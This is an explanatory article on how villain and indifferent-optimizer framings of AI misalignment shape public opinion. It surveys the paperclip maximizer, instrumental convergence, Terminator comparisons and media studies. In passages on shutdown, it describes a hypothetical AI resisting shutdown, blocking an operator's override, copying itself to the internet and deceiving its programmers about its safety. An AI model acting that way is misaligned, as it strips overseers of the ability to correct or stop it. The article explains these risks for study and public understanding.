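# How villain and indifference framings of AI misalignment shape public and policymaker understanding

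## Two pictures of a dangerous AI: the villain and the indifferent optimizer

AI misalignment is a mismatch between what an artificial intelligence system pursues and what its makers or users want. Researchers use the word for faults of very different severity. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, found three uses in the technical literature: a system may do its task less well than it should, its use may feed harmful social trends, or it may optimize for undesirable effects in the world. A chatbot that invents a court case is misaligned in the first and mildest sense. The most severe case is a future system, more capable than people, that takes control from them and uses the world for something nobody chose. Such a system would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

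People who describe dangerous AI to the public mainly use two pictures. In the villain picture, the AI hates people or wants to rule them. In the indifferent optimizer picture, it has no feelings about people and harms them because its goal doesn't take them into account. Experiments and surveys can test whether the choice of picture changes what the public believes, how plausible the danger seems and which laws people support, but they need definitions precise enough to tell which picture a given text contains.

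Communication scholars call this kind of choice framing, which means presenting a subject so that some features stand out. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) lists four functions of frames: defining a problem, diagnosing its cause, passing moral judgement and suggesting a remedy. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American news, which treated civil wars abroad as the problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and recommended supporting the other side. A text need not perform all four functions, and many sentences perform none.

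Framing can strongly affect people's choices. Entman recounts an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that the safer programme would save 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When told that 400 people would die under the same programme, 22 percent did. Those two descriptions give the same outcome, but the two pictures of AI describe different machines, one that hates people and one whose goal omits them. Somebody who reacts differently to them may simply be responding to different information.

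### The two framings defined

The villain framing presents a dangerous AI as hostile, with motives such as hatred, revenge or a wish to rule. The indifference framing presents it as having no ill will but pursuing a goal that gives no weight to human welfare.

| | Villain framing | Indifference framing |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's motive | Hatred, revenge or a wish to rule | Some other goal, in which people do not figure |
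| The kind of mind it needs | Humanlike, with feelings and usually consciousness | Skill at prediction and planning; consciousness is optional |
| Why people come to harm | Harm is the aim | Harm is a side effect or a step on the way |
| Who is to blame | Chiefly the machine | The people who set its goal and released it |
| What would help | Defeating it, caging it or never giving it weapons | Better goals, systems that accept shutdown, or waiting until engineers can supply both |

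An invented accident puts the columns to work. An AI system runs the ventilation in a cold store, and its operators have told it to cut the electricity bill. One night it leaves the fans off and blocks a technician's attempt to override it, and three workers collapse. A newspaper could report the night in either of these sentences:

> *Villain:* The AI in charge of a cold store turned on its staff last night, fighting off a technician who tried to stop it while three workers gasped for air.

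> *Indifference:* Last night, an AI told to cut a cold store's power bill, but given no instructions about the air inside, kept the fans off and blocked a technician's override. Three workers collapsed.

Both sentences describe the same problem but give it different causes. "Turned on" and "fighting off" imply a grudge that nothing in the event establishes, and the villain sentence leaves out the electricity bill, which is why the fans stopped. The change in cause also shifts the blame, because a reader of the villain sentence has only the machine to be angry with, while a reader of the indifference sentence may wonder who wrote those orders. Neither sentence proposes a remedy, which is common in Entman's account, and readers will supply their own.

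The pair also shows how hard it is to compare the two framings fairly. The indifference sentence explains more, so if readers in an experiment found it more convincing, the experimenter would have to rule out that the extra explanation persuaded them, rather than the absence of malice.

### The argument behind the indifference picture

The villain picture needs little explaining because people already know what an enemy is. The indifference picture depends on a chain of premises, and a listener who misses one may find the conclusion absurd.

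The stock example of an indifferent optimizer is the paperclip maximizer. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in giving it that goal. It turns the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories, though neither it nor its programmers wish anyone harm.

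The argument starts from the claim that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Many people object that a truly intelligent being would see that paperclips are pointless, or that killing is wrong. Bostrom answers that even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational agent, a system could plan very well and still lack whatever faculty grasps them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues for the thesis from David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky (2015) says that for any mind that recoils from a universe of paperclips,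 he can describe a slightly different mind with that one preference reversed. Philosophers still dispute whether sufficiently intelligent beings would converge on moral truths. The thesis is about what is possible, not what engineers are likely to build.

So the argument also needs the premise that the goal a system ends up with will probably leave out things people care about. *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the text of a talk at Google by Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, illustrates this with the enchanted broom of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. The broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The apprentice who wrote that rule also cares about many things the score omits, including a flooded workshop (minus 10 in Soares's illustrative numbers) and a death (minus 1,000,000). Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that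 a system optimizing for some variables will often push the ones it has no instructions about to extreme values. Air quality was one such variable in the cold store.

Engineers train today's systems with rewards rather than just writing them a scoring rule of this kind, but a similar problem arises. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, so developers largely do not know which one they have instilled. They add that some current systems already knowingly break rules to get reward.

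Bostrom also argues that, whatever a system's final goal, it is more likely to succeed if it stays in operation, keeps the goal unaltered, thinks better, and has better technology and more resources. He calls this instrumental convergence. It applies even to modest goals. In Bostrom's example, a system that has to make just 32 paperclips could, after making them, use extra resources to check the count again and again. Each check would gain less, but the system would have no reason to stop unless something else scored higher. Similarly, Soares's broom, when 99.9 percent certain that the cauldron is full, would still put any spare effort into becoming more certain.

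The AI would then treat people as material and as obstacles. Bostrom says in a footnote that human beings might be threats to it and are certainly physical resources. Yudkowsky (2008) gives the best-known statement of this point in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you". He adds that you are made of atoms, which it can use for something else. Just before this, he says that such an AI would not need robot armies. Rendall and colleagues borrow a gentler image from the physicist Stephen Hawking, in which the manager of a hydroelectric project floods an anthill without hating ants.

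Finally, the system has to be able to get its way, and much of the serious disagreement is about whether it could. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives counterarguments to each argument. One is that power takes many forms, and greater competence may not beat all of them. Another is that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations, which pursue their own goals more competently than any individual and have not ended humanity. A third is that it is unclear whether AI systems will tend to have goals that are bad for people. Rendall and colleagues, who take the danger very seriously, cite a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who thought it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

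Someone who finds the indifference picture implausible could therefore doubt any of several steps, only some of which concern motive. They might, for example, accept that a machine could do harm without malice but doubt that it could win.

Accepting the whole argument doesn't settle what to do either. In 2003 Bostrom concluded that overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible, because it could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology in war. Rendall and colleagues give much the same account of the danger but urge the United States to avoid provoking a race to build it. The entries in the bottom row of the table are therefore the least specific to their columns, since "Do not build it" would fit in either.

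### Why avoiding shutdown looks like hostility

An instrumental goal is something pursued because it helps achieve another goal, and the one that matters most for public perception is staying switched on. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2016) argues in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play once somebody turns it off. It doesn't have to value its own existence to do this. Bostrom makes the same point about systems that aren't designed to value survival for its own sake.

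Suppose, using invented numbers, that the broom estimates a 0.999 chance of a full cauldron if it keeps working and a 0.6 chance if the apprentice stops it now. Being stopped would lower its expected score by 0.399, so any available action that prevents the stop raises the score, as long as the action itself lowers it by less than that. The calculation has no term for the apprentice or for the broom's survival.

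A more capable system has more such actions to choose from. Soares mentions that it could copy itself to the internet or trick its programmers into thinking it is safe. An onlooker would see a machine that resists, hides and lies, as an enemy would. The onlooker often can't tell from behavior alone which picture is right, so real incidents of AI systems evading controls can reinforce both.

The obvious repair is to award the system points for being suspended whenever someone has pressed the off button. Soares explains that this falls short because it gives the system an incentive to cause or prevent the press, whichever makes points easier to earn. When he gave the talk, researchers had found no rule that would at once let operators switch a system off freely, give it no incentive to influence them, and give it a reason to keep the switch working.

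Even specialists use words that can bring a villain to mind. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers counteract them. Bostrom thought the word unhelpful because it suggests a psychological tug. He observed that nobody would say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although doing so serves many human purposes.

### Misuse and general doom

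Two other kinds of message are often described as being about AI risk. One is misuse framing, which presents the danger as people using AI to do harm. If a saboteur had instructed the cold store's system to suffocate the staff, the system would have done exactly what its user wanted. The saboteur would be to blame, and the remedies would be those for crime: access control, policing and punishment. An academic paper about "misalignment" may also cover misuse. Jha and colleagues, for example, treat malicious use as one source of the social kind of misalignment. Writers in the indifference tradition usually distinguish misuse from misalignment. Yudkowsky argues that it will not much matter whether nice or bad people build advanced AI first if even the nice ones do not know how to make it safe.

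General doom messages warn that AI could destroy humanity but give no mechanism. Two arguments on the AI Impacts list are close to this type. One is that AI will have very large effects and that large effects bring large risks. The other rests on expert opinion. AI Impacts reports that experts' median estimates of the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power frequently fall between 0.4 and 5 percent. Someone could accept either argument while picturing a tyrant, a paperclip factory, a terrorist or nothing at all. In Entman's terms, such a message defines a problem without identifying its cause. He locates frames in the audience and the surrounding culture as well as in the text, so people may well supply a cause from ideas they already have, and for AI much of that material comes from films.

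Many studies of public opinion test messages about misuse or general doom, so their results are only indirect evidence about the villain and indifference framings.

### Three hard cases

Both definitions depend on the AI's motive, so if an AI matches the villain in some rows of the table and the indifferent optimizer in others, we classify it by motive. We can use three familiar stories to test how well this works.

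A writer who posts as skluug on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that Skynet, the military computer network in *The Terminator* (1984) and its first sequel, has an instrumental motive for attacking people, although it looks like a pure villain. Skluug found no hatred in the films' dialogue. In the first film, a soldier from the future explains that Skynet saw all people as a threat and decided to exterminate them in a microsecond. In the sequel, Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fights back. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar real possibility in which people fear that an AI will gain the upper hand, the AI anticipates a shutdown, and each side has an incentive to strike first even if both would rather cooperate.

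The reading is right about the quoted lines, but in them Skynet has no further goal that survival would serve, such as making paperclips, so its survival looks more like an end than a means. The audience of the first film also sees a machine in the shape of a man use guns to hunt a woman. Near the end, fire burns away its flesh, and a metal skeleton with red eyes comes after her. Although the cause stated in the script is close to the indifference framing, the images clearly fit the villain framing. A researcher who shows people a still from the film is therefore testing villain framing, regardless of the dialogue.

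HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has features of both the villain and the indifferent optimizer. HAL reports a fault that the astronauts cannot find, they discuss disconnecting it, and it kills all but one of the crew. The Future of Life Institute's *MIRI* (2015), an article from a think tank that works on AI risk, groups HAL with Skynet as a science-fiction cliché and adds that a real AI could endanger people without malevolence or even consciousness. skluug instead places HAL with the indifferent machines, because it kills to prevent a shutdown that would jeopardize the mission. Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name supports skluug's reading and gives a deeper cause. The mission's planners had ordered HAL to conceal the purpose of the voyage from the two waking astronauts, which conflicted with its basic function of reporting information accurately. That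 puts a good share of the blame on the planners. HAL's mind is more like the villain's, since it pleads with the surviving astronaut and says it is afraid as he disconnects it. Its motive is closer to indifference, though it may have given the crew's lives some weight and judged the mission more important.

The sorcerer's apprentice is the cleanest of the three, and Soares recommends it over the Terminator. In Disney's *Fantasia* (1940), Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. When he chops it up with an axe, every splinter becomes a new broom and keeps carrying water. The broom has no face, no voice and no grudge. But the splinters revive by magic, not because the broom foresaw the axe, so the film shows the outcome of shutdown avoidance without the reasoning behind it. The ending is also misleading, because the sorcerer returns and clears the flood with a gesture,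 and a viewer could reasonably conclude that the workshop needed a more competent apprentice. Soares made the harsher claim that even well-intentioned people could not yet use a general AI system to do good.

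## The Terminator comparison in news coverage and advocacy

People who warn about misaligned AI have long complained that journalists illustrate it with the Terminator. In a 2018 conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, quoted by skluug, Yudkowsky said that all sides were annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article about the subject. He was exaggerating, since researchers who examined individual AI news items found the film and its robots in only a minority of them. Most of these researchers, though, counted related things rather than hostile robots themselves, such as mentions of fictional machines, pictures of any kind of robot, words for danger and warnings of extinction.

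### Coverage before ChatGPT

The most direct count of film references is small and old. Obozintsev's master's thesis, *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), took a random tenth of the stories that *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, *USA Today* and CNN ran between 2007 and 2017 with "artificial intelligence" in the headline or opening lines. Nine of the 64 stories (14 percent) mentioned a fictional AI, and the Terminator films came up four times. With so few stories, the true share mentioning a fictional AI could be anywhere from about 8 to 25 percent. The Terminator typically appeared in stories about autonomous weapons, where the subject was a machine that shoots people. HAL 9000 appeared in stories about computers that might talk or think like people. So reporters mostly weren't using the Terminator to explain misalignment.

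Obozintsev also found 21 items that warned of a technology escaping control, although the coders may have agreed on that category partly by chance. Forty-three items presented AI as social progress.

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, coded 208 articles that three leading American dailies published between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. The tone was cautious, and the articles focused more on everyday uses and current effects than on speculative futures. Sanguinetti (2025), in *The coverage of AI in the news media*, reviewed 55 studies from many countries and found coverage that was generally positive and more speculative. The two papers' findings on speculation differ, perhaps because they cover different outlets and years, but neither paper describes a press preoccupied with killer machines.

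### Coverage after ChatGPT

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared news articles about AI from the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the *Daily Mail*. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it. They used software to tag each sentence that mentioned AI with the kinds of situation it described, such as a warning or a crime. The share of articles with at least one danger-related tag rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent.

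A sentence could be tagged for danger even if AI wasn't the source, as when it described software that catches fraudsters, so two annotators read 400 of the tagged sentences, half from each period. One annotator judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of the sentences before the launch and 64 percent after it. The other's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud, which belong to misuse framing. But broad or unspecified threats, which are close to general doom messages, also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent by one annotator's count and from 16 to 30.5 percent by the other's.

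The share of sentences that used human-like language, presenting AI as a thinker or speaker, fell from 3.22 percent before the launch to 2.33 percent after it, even as alarm spread. The number of such sentences still rose from 190 to 1,011, so someone who followed the news would have seen far more of them. The count excludes pronouns and human names for chatbots.

Few news articles that report harms from AI mention extinction or other existential risks. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to list the harms in 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, dated January 2022 to October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that reported any harm, 7.24 percent mentioned existential risk, a category that included extinction, loss of control and misalignment. Those roughly 1,180 articles made up under 3 percent of the full sample.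 The figure is rough, because in some categories more than a third of the model's labels differed from human coders' labels. Half of the articles that reported harm dealt with societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception.

Worldwide, existential risk appeared in 9.1 percent of harm-reporting articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 percent of those from left-leaning ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) describes a related contrast in US coverage of unsafe AI. Right-leaning outlets wrote about annihilation and loss of control over civilization, while left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots whose guardrails break easily. The paper supports this contrast with examples rather than counts. It does give figures for malicious use, which appeared in between 31 and 39 percent of harm-reporting articles in each of the six countries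 compared. A regular reader would have encountered human wrongdoers far more often than a machine acting on its own motives.

### Robots in pictures

An editor can put a menacing robot above a sober article, so word counts could miss much of the villain framing. Maggie Mustaklem, a design researcher at Oxford, argues in the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?* that newsrooms should drop such outdated images. Her objection is that they are inaccurate, since a language model has no body.

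In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues (2025) checked this complaint against 818 images from six German newspapers and magazines. Robots made up 16 percent of the pictured objects in 2019 and 7 percent in the year from November 2022, and they seldom accompanied articles about chatbots and other generative AI. People were the most common subject in both periods, at 44 and 45 percent. Because the later period had more than four times as many images, the number of robots still roughly doubled, from about 35 to 67, and nearly all of the later ones were humanoid. The coders recorded what each picture showed, but not whether a robot looked threatening.

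Another image study suggests the opposite. *The thousand faces of images in AI news* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used software to sort pictures from AI news into clusters, and identified sensationalism as one of three broad visual frames. According to Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues, the study found that robots were the most common type of image and became more common between 2015 and 2019. The two results may be compatible, because the German decline came after 2019. By then journalists had a real product to show, and ChatGPT was among the most frequently pictured computer objects.

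An average across all AI stories can also hide patterns in the stories about danger. *Robots and Code*, a case study of German quality media from January to September 2024, describes a tendency to use images of robots, androids and lines of code, particularly to illustrate AI's dangers. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* also notes that some articles about extinction carry a Terminator still, but concludes that industry voices lead the coverage overall.

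These samples all end by October 2024, so they predate the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that research on public talk about AI at this scale is still fairly sparse, and Sanguinetti found a lack of studies connecting coverage to what the public believes. The counts show that Yudkowsky overstated how often the Terminator appears, but they can't show whether he was right to object to the comparison, because people who have seen the film can think of it without a newspaper mentioning it.

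### Why some advocates disown the film

In March 2021 the journalist Matthew Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* on the podcast *The Weeds* and asked his guest, fellow journalist Kelsey Piper, whether that was for real. In skluug's transcript, Piper answered that AI risk doesn't look much like the film. She thought science fiction had damaged work on the problem, because people imagine robots that develop "a deep loathing for humanity" and arrive with guns, and so naturally find the danger ridiculous. Piper preferred a comparison with the cigarette company Philip Morris, presumably because a firm can do great harm in pursuit of profit without wishing its customers ill.

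She says the film makes people laugh, and that they then laugh at the real concern too. She also says the film is inaccurate because it puts the danger in the wrong place. Either claim could be true without the other.

The Future of Life Institute's list of myths about AI includes the beliefs that the danger comes from malice, consciousness or robot bodies. The institute points out that a misaligned system could do its damage through an internet connection, without a robot body. Each mistake could lead to bad policy. People may wait for evidence that machines have feelings if they think the danger requires consciousness, or see no need to restrict software if they think it requires a metal body.

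Readers who disagreed with skluug's essay also complained about how the Terminator films end. The films mostly show people fighting robots and sometimes winning, but several of these readers expected people to lose to a superintelligent AI almost at once, without anything resembling a war. They thought the films make the danger look too survivable, even though the story is about the near-extermination of humanity. The complaint is fair if superintelligence is what they fear.

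### Why skluug and Yglesias accept it

skluug reduces the case for concern to two premises: people may eventually build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. Both are in the film, so an advocate who is asked about Skynet should say yes. The essay's defence of Skynet's motive depends on reading the dialogue in a particular way, but its argument about communication doesn't.

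That argument starts from why people find the film silly. skluug thinks it is largely because an AI exterminates humanity, which is also what the advocate warns about. A listener who hears "it's not like the Terminator", followed by a story in which machines wipe everyone out, may suspect that they have misunderstood or that the speaker is hiding something. If skluug is right about why the film seems silly, changing the comparison only delays the ridicule. But if people are mainly laughing at the time travel and Arnold Schwarzenegger's one-liners, an advocate can drop those and keep the rest.

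The essay also describes a writer who may have distorted the danger by trying to avoid the Terminator comparison. The journalist Dylan Matthews wrote a Vox article arguing that an AI disaster would be creepier than the Terminator. He drew on a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek influence, and took this to mean influence over people, like a lobbyist's. Christiano later explained that he meant control over resources generally, with control of the military as a central example, which is much closer to Skynet. Matthews replied to skluug that he hadn't seen the film in a while and would be clearer about "influence" in future.

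skluug hopes that fiction could also build political support, and cites the philosopher Toby Ord on asteroids. People saw a comet hit Jupiter, two asteroid films followed, and work on the threat won lasting support from both American parties. But the comet was real and came first, so it is hard to say how much the films contributed. Ord himself was not optimistic about repeating the success with other risks.

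Yglesias had never been comfortable with Piper's answer, and he took up skluug's argument in *The case for Terminator analogies*, an essay in his newsletter, Slow Boring. He accepts more of Piper's complaint than his title suggests. He says most people remember an android in a leather jacket, and if they think that's the worry, they will understandably take the speaker for an idiot. The useful part of the story happens offscreen, when Skynet starts a nuclear war. In his reading, somebody has told Skynet to eliminate threats, and it concludes that all humans are threats. That would make Skynet a fairly good example of an indifferent optimizer with a badly specified goal. The instruction is his inference, though, since there isn't one in the lines he quotes.

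The essay includes a sample conversation for an AI safety researcher at a party. Asked whether the work is about something like the Terminator, the researcher says "Basically!" and then explains that nobody is worried about androids with shotguns, only about a defence system that comes to treat humanity as the threat. Piper and Yglesias both explain how the concern differs from the film, and much of their disagreement is over whether to begin the answer with no, as Piper does, or yes, as Yglesias does.

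Yglesias also likes the film's politics. The heroes of *Terminator 2* destroy the research behind Skynet, but the next film shows that they only delayed Skynet. He concludes that sabotage or a national ban would fail, because rival militaries would continue the work, and that somebody has to solve the technical problem of building a safe system. Another viewer could take the same plot as an argument for an international ban.

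His weakest argument relies on a BBC article, which he quotes, in which AI researchers who dismiss the danger blame the Terminator for spreading misplaced fear. He concludes that researchers who take the danger seriously should embrace it. But the compla's shows only that the critics think the film frightens people, whereas Piper thinks it makes people scoff. Both could be right about different people, or about the same person, who might be frightened by the film but still scoff when a speaker mentions it at work.

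### Engineers, officials and everyone else

One critic replied to skluug that advocates mainly need to persuade machine-learning engineers and policy staff, not the average cinemagoer. Many of these people were already sceptical, the critic argued, and busy people decide quickly whether an idea deserves their attention. They may also suspect that the speaker got the worry from a film. skluug answered that the comparison might put off some audiences and attract others. The critic agreed but said the two effects don't cancel out, because the people it puts off have more say over what gets built.

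Which audience matters more depends partly on how hard the technical problem is. If companies building advanced AI can solve it with some help from academics, advocates need to convince a few thousand specialists. If it needs public money on the scale of the Apollo programme, voters have to understand it too. skluug doubted that anybody could explain instrumental convergence to every stranger at a party. Even then, advocates might have to convince the specialists first. Public interest in climate change followed agreement among experts, as skluug acknowledged, and AI experts had not reached agreement.

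Another reader, who often explained AI risk to newcomers, reported that the Terminator rarely made the risk seem less plausible to them. Most could separate the time travel from the core concern, and the film made the danger feel more real. This is one person's observation of people who were willing to listen, but most of this debate consists of guesses about how other people will react.

The essay's author later withdrew the claim that rejecting the comparison is "fundamentally dishonest" as too idealistic, because similarity is largely subjective and a short pitch leaves no room for qualifications. The author also accepted that the essay should have said it was about existential risk from misalignment, since nobody would want to compare a biased hiring algorithm to Skynet. The author still preferred to say yes to the comparison, because an audience that hears only "no, not like the Terminator"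 may come away with no picture of the risk at all.

### Analogies that pass for arguments

Some critics object to nearly all analogies for AI risk, including Piper's comparison to a cigarette company. They say speakers choose an analogy for the image it brings to mind, and listeners then treat the image as evidence. For example, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but maul you as an adult. On the critics' view, she could also have chosen a golden retriever, since people raise those too, but it would not have suited her conclusion.

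The objection depends on a distinction between showing that something is possible and showing that it is likely. The example of a chimpanzee shows that careful upbringing doesn't guarantee a safe adult, but it isn't evidence of how often AI training will go wrong. To address that, a speaker has to discuss how engineers train and test AI systems. Skynet can likewise help somebody imagine a machine that attacks people because they threaten it, but the film isn't evidence that this is likely, since the screenwriters included a war because the plot required one. skluug's argument rests on its two premises, which the film illustrates, so the objection applies mainly to listeners who remember the film and forget the premises.

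A defender of analogies replied that the alternatives are not much more rigorous for systems that don't exist yet. One of the critics had described a future of helpful, well-integrated AI as a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. The defender pointed out that "straightforward" is itself a metaphor, and that an analogy at least makes clear what the speaker is relying on. This defence is reasonable for a long discussion, where someone can offer an analogy such as "golden retriever" and get a reply, but it is weaker for a headline or a thirty-second advertisement.

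### Which claims can be tested

Much of the dispute is about how listeners react, and experiments or simple questions could settle a good part of it.

| Claim | A way to test it |
|---|---|
| Mentioning the film makes people dismiss the danger | Give random groups the same explanation with and without the film, then ask how plausible the danger seems |
| Denying the likeness confuses people | Start one version with "yes, like the Terminator" and another with "no", then ask what the speaker was warning about |
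| People remember the android and forget Skynet | Ask them to describe the threat in the film before anyone explains it |
| Engineers and policy staff react worse than the public | Run the same experiment on each group |
| Listeners treat an analogy as evidence | Ask how likely the danger is, before and after a comparison that adds no facts |

Surveys cannot determine whether Skynet is an indifferent optimizer or how much an advocate may simplify without being dishonest, because both are questions of interpretation.

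An experimenter would also have to decide what counts as success, because the two sides want different things from the listener. Piper worries about whether the danger sounds believable. skluug says the most important thing is to convey that the danger matters a lot, and would trade several listeners who find the case reasonable for one who is truly alarmed. A film about the near-extinction of humanity could easily make the danger seem both more serious and less believable, in which case each would be right about the outcome they care about.

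## What hostile-robot films, images and human-like language do to opinion

Piper and skluug disagree about what happens when a speaker mentions the Terminator. Others make the broader claim that the public's fear of AI comes from films. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru says that pop culture has "this huge power to shape peoples' thinking". *Robocalypse?*, a research paper on attitudes to autonomous robots, treats it as clear in its introduction that films such as *The Matrix* affect those attitudes. If people are reacting to fiction, officials and companies have a reason to discount public concern about AI.

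The claim depends on four premises:

1. Films mostly show AI as hostile.
2. People have those films in mind when they think about AI.
3. People treat the films as a guide to what real AI will do.
4. The films turn people against AI.

The premise about cause is the hardest to test, because researchers can't randomly assign people to grow up without science fiction. Instead, they have given people small reminders of hostile robots, or compared people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who don't.

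### What people picture

The best-known robots in film are hostile, but others are not. Even the Terminator series includes both kinds, since Schwarzenegger's machine protects a child in the second film. In *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013), Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, argued from examples that American films and television vary a great deal in how they portray lethal robots. Carpenter thought the more interesting question was why the robot uprising had become the version everybody cites. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier writers who thought that menacing portrayals outnumber friendly ones, but notes that those writers hadn't counted systematically.

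Brewer and colleagues also have the best evidence on whether people think of films when they think about AI. In March 2020 they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults for the first thing that came to mind about artificial intelligence. About 11 percent mentioned science fiction. Only 35 people, under 2 percent, named the Terminator or Skynet, and ten named HAL or *2001*. About 13 percent mentioned a danger, including surveillance and lost jobs, and 56 people (3 percent) wrote about AI taking over or ending the world. Only about 1 percent mentioned both a danger and a film.

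These numbers probably understate how many people had films in mind, because many answers were a single word or a short phrase. The most common specific answer was "robots", from 554 people. Since most real examples of AI are software, these people may have got the idea from film or television. Still, people who mentioned science fiction were about as supportive of AI as others with similar backgrounds and media habits. People who mentioned a danger were about a quarter of a point less supportive on a five-point scale.

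People can also have a film in mind without believing it. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, none of whom studied science or engineering. They asked the students to imagine a very bad future with AI, however unlikely, and separately asked what they expected to happen. For the bad future, many thought first of the Terminator, and about a third of the students used a film as shorthand for a whole scenario. One said "Like the Matrix!" The students' descriptions of good futures were short and vague, and few films came to mind.

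But the students did not usually expect the film plots to come true. They thought milder versions of the same problems could be real. A student might, for example, dismiss the idea of a war against robots but still worry about people becoming useless, as in the Pixar film *WALL-E*. Sixty students in one city can't show how common this is, and the interviews can't show whether the film caused the milder worry or was just a handy way to describe it. The interviews do show that someone can talk fluently about a machine uprising without finding it plausible.

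### The "killer robots" label

Campaigners who want a treaty against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". In 2013 the *Forbes* contributor Gregory McNeal accused the campaign of scare tactics. The accusation made sense only if the label scared people, so Carpenter tested whether it did in a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans and reported the results on the blog Duck of Minerva. Half the respondents answered a question about "lethal robots", and the other half answered a version in dry military language. A second question described either a campaign to stop "killer robots" or one to ban "fully autonomous weapons".

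The answers barely differed, and only within the survey's margin of error. A majority opposed the weapons under either wording, and nearly 40 percent opposed them strongly. But with 500 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference is about six percentage points, so Carpenter could have missed a labeling effect of three or four points.

A reader of the post had the opposite worry, close to Piper's, that the label might remind people of the Terminator and make a serious issue easy to belittle. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test both possibilities and had found little effect either way. An unchanged average doesn't quite rule out either effect, because the label could alarm some people and amuse about as many others.

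The pattern of opposition to killer robots also fits poorly with the idea that films scared people into it. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, opposition was most concentrated among highly educated people, well-informed people and the military. One wouldn't expect these groups to judge a real weapons programme by what they had seen in films.

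In 2018 Carpenter and Kevin Young published a fuller experiment, which they summarized for Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series on a list of popular science fiction they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. The experiment also varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots".

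Young and Carpenter found that neither the label nor the order of the questions had a significant effect in the sample as a whole. Only the most devoted science fiction viewers were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger still when the film questions came first.

The researchers chose the order of the questions, so the stronger reaction is some evidence that thinking about films can affect the answers of people who know them well. But this result comes from one subgroup in one survey, and subgroups often differ by chance, so it needs repeating. Young and Carpenter also asked people to explain their views. Few mentioned science fiction and most gave moral or tactical reasons, so the researchers concluded that Americans' opposition comes mainly from legitimate fears about the weapons themselves. That may be right, although people can't always say where a fear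 came from.

The study is also about weapons, and a person can oppose a missile that chooses its own targets because it might hit a school bus, without having any view on whether AI systems will turn on their makers. A label that doesn't change public opinion may still get a campaign into the newspapers. Carpenter's *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* used interviews with campaigners to study science fiction's influence on policymaking itself.

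### Pictures of Skynet and Ultron

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested the kind of picture that Yudkowsky complained about. Their experiment was part of the same March 2020 survey, in which all 1,936 people read a short definition of AI. The researchers combined four texts with four sets of images, making 16 groups.

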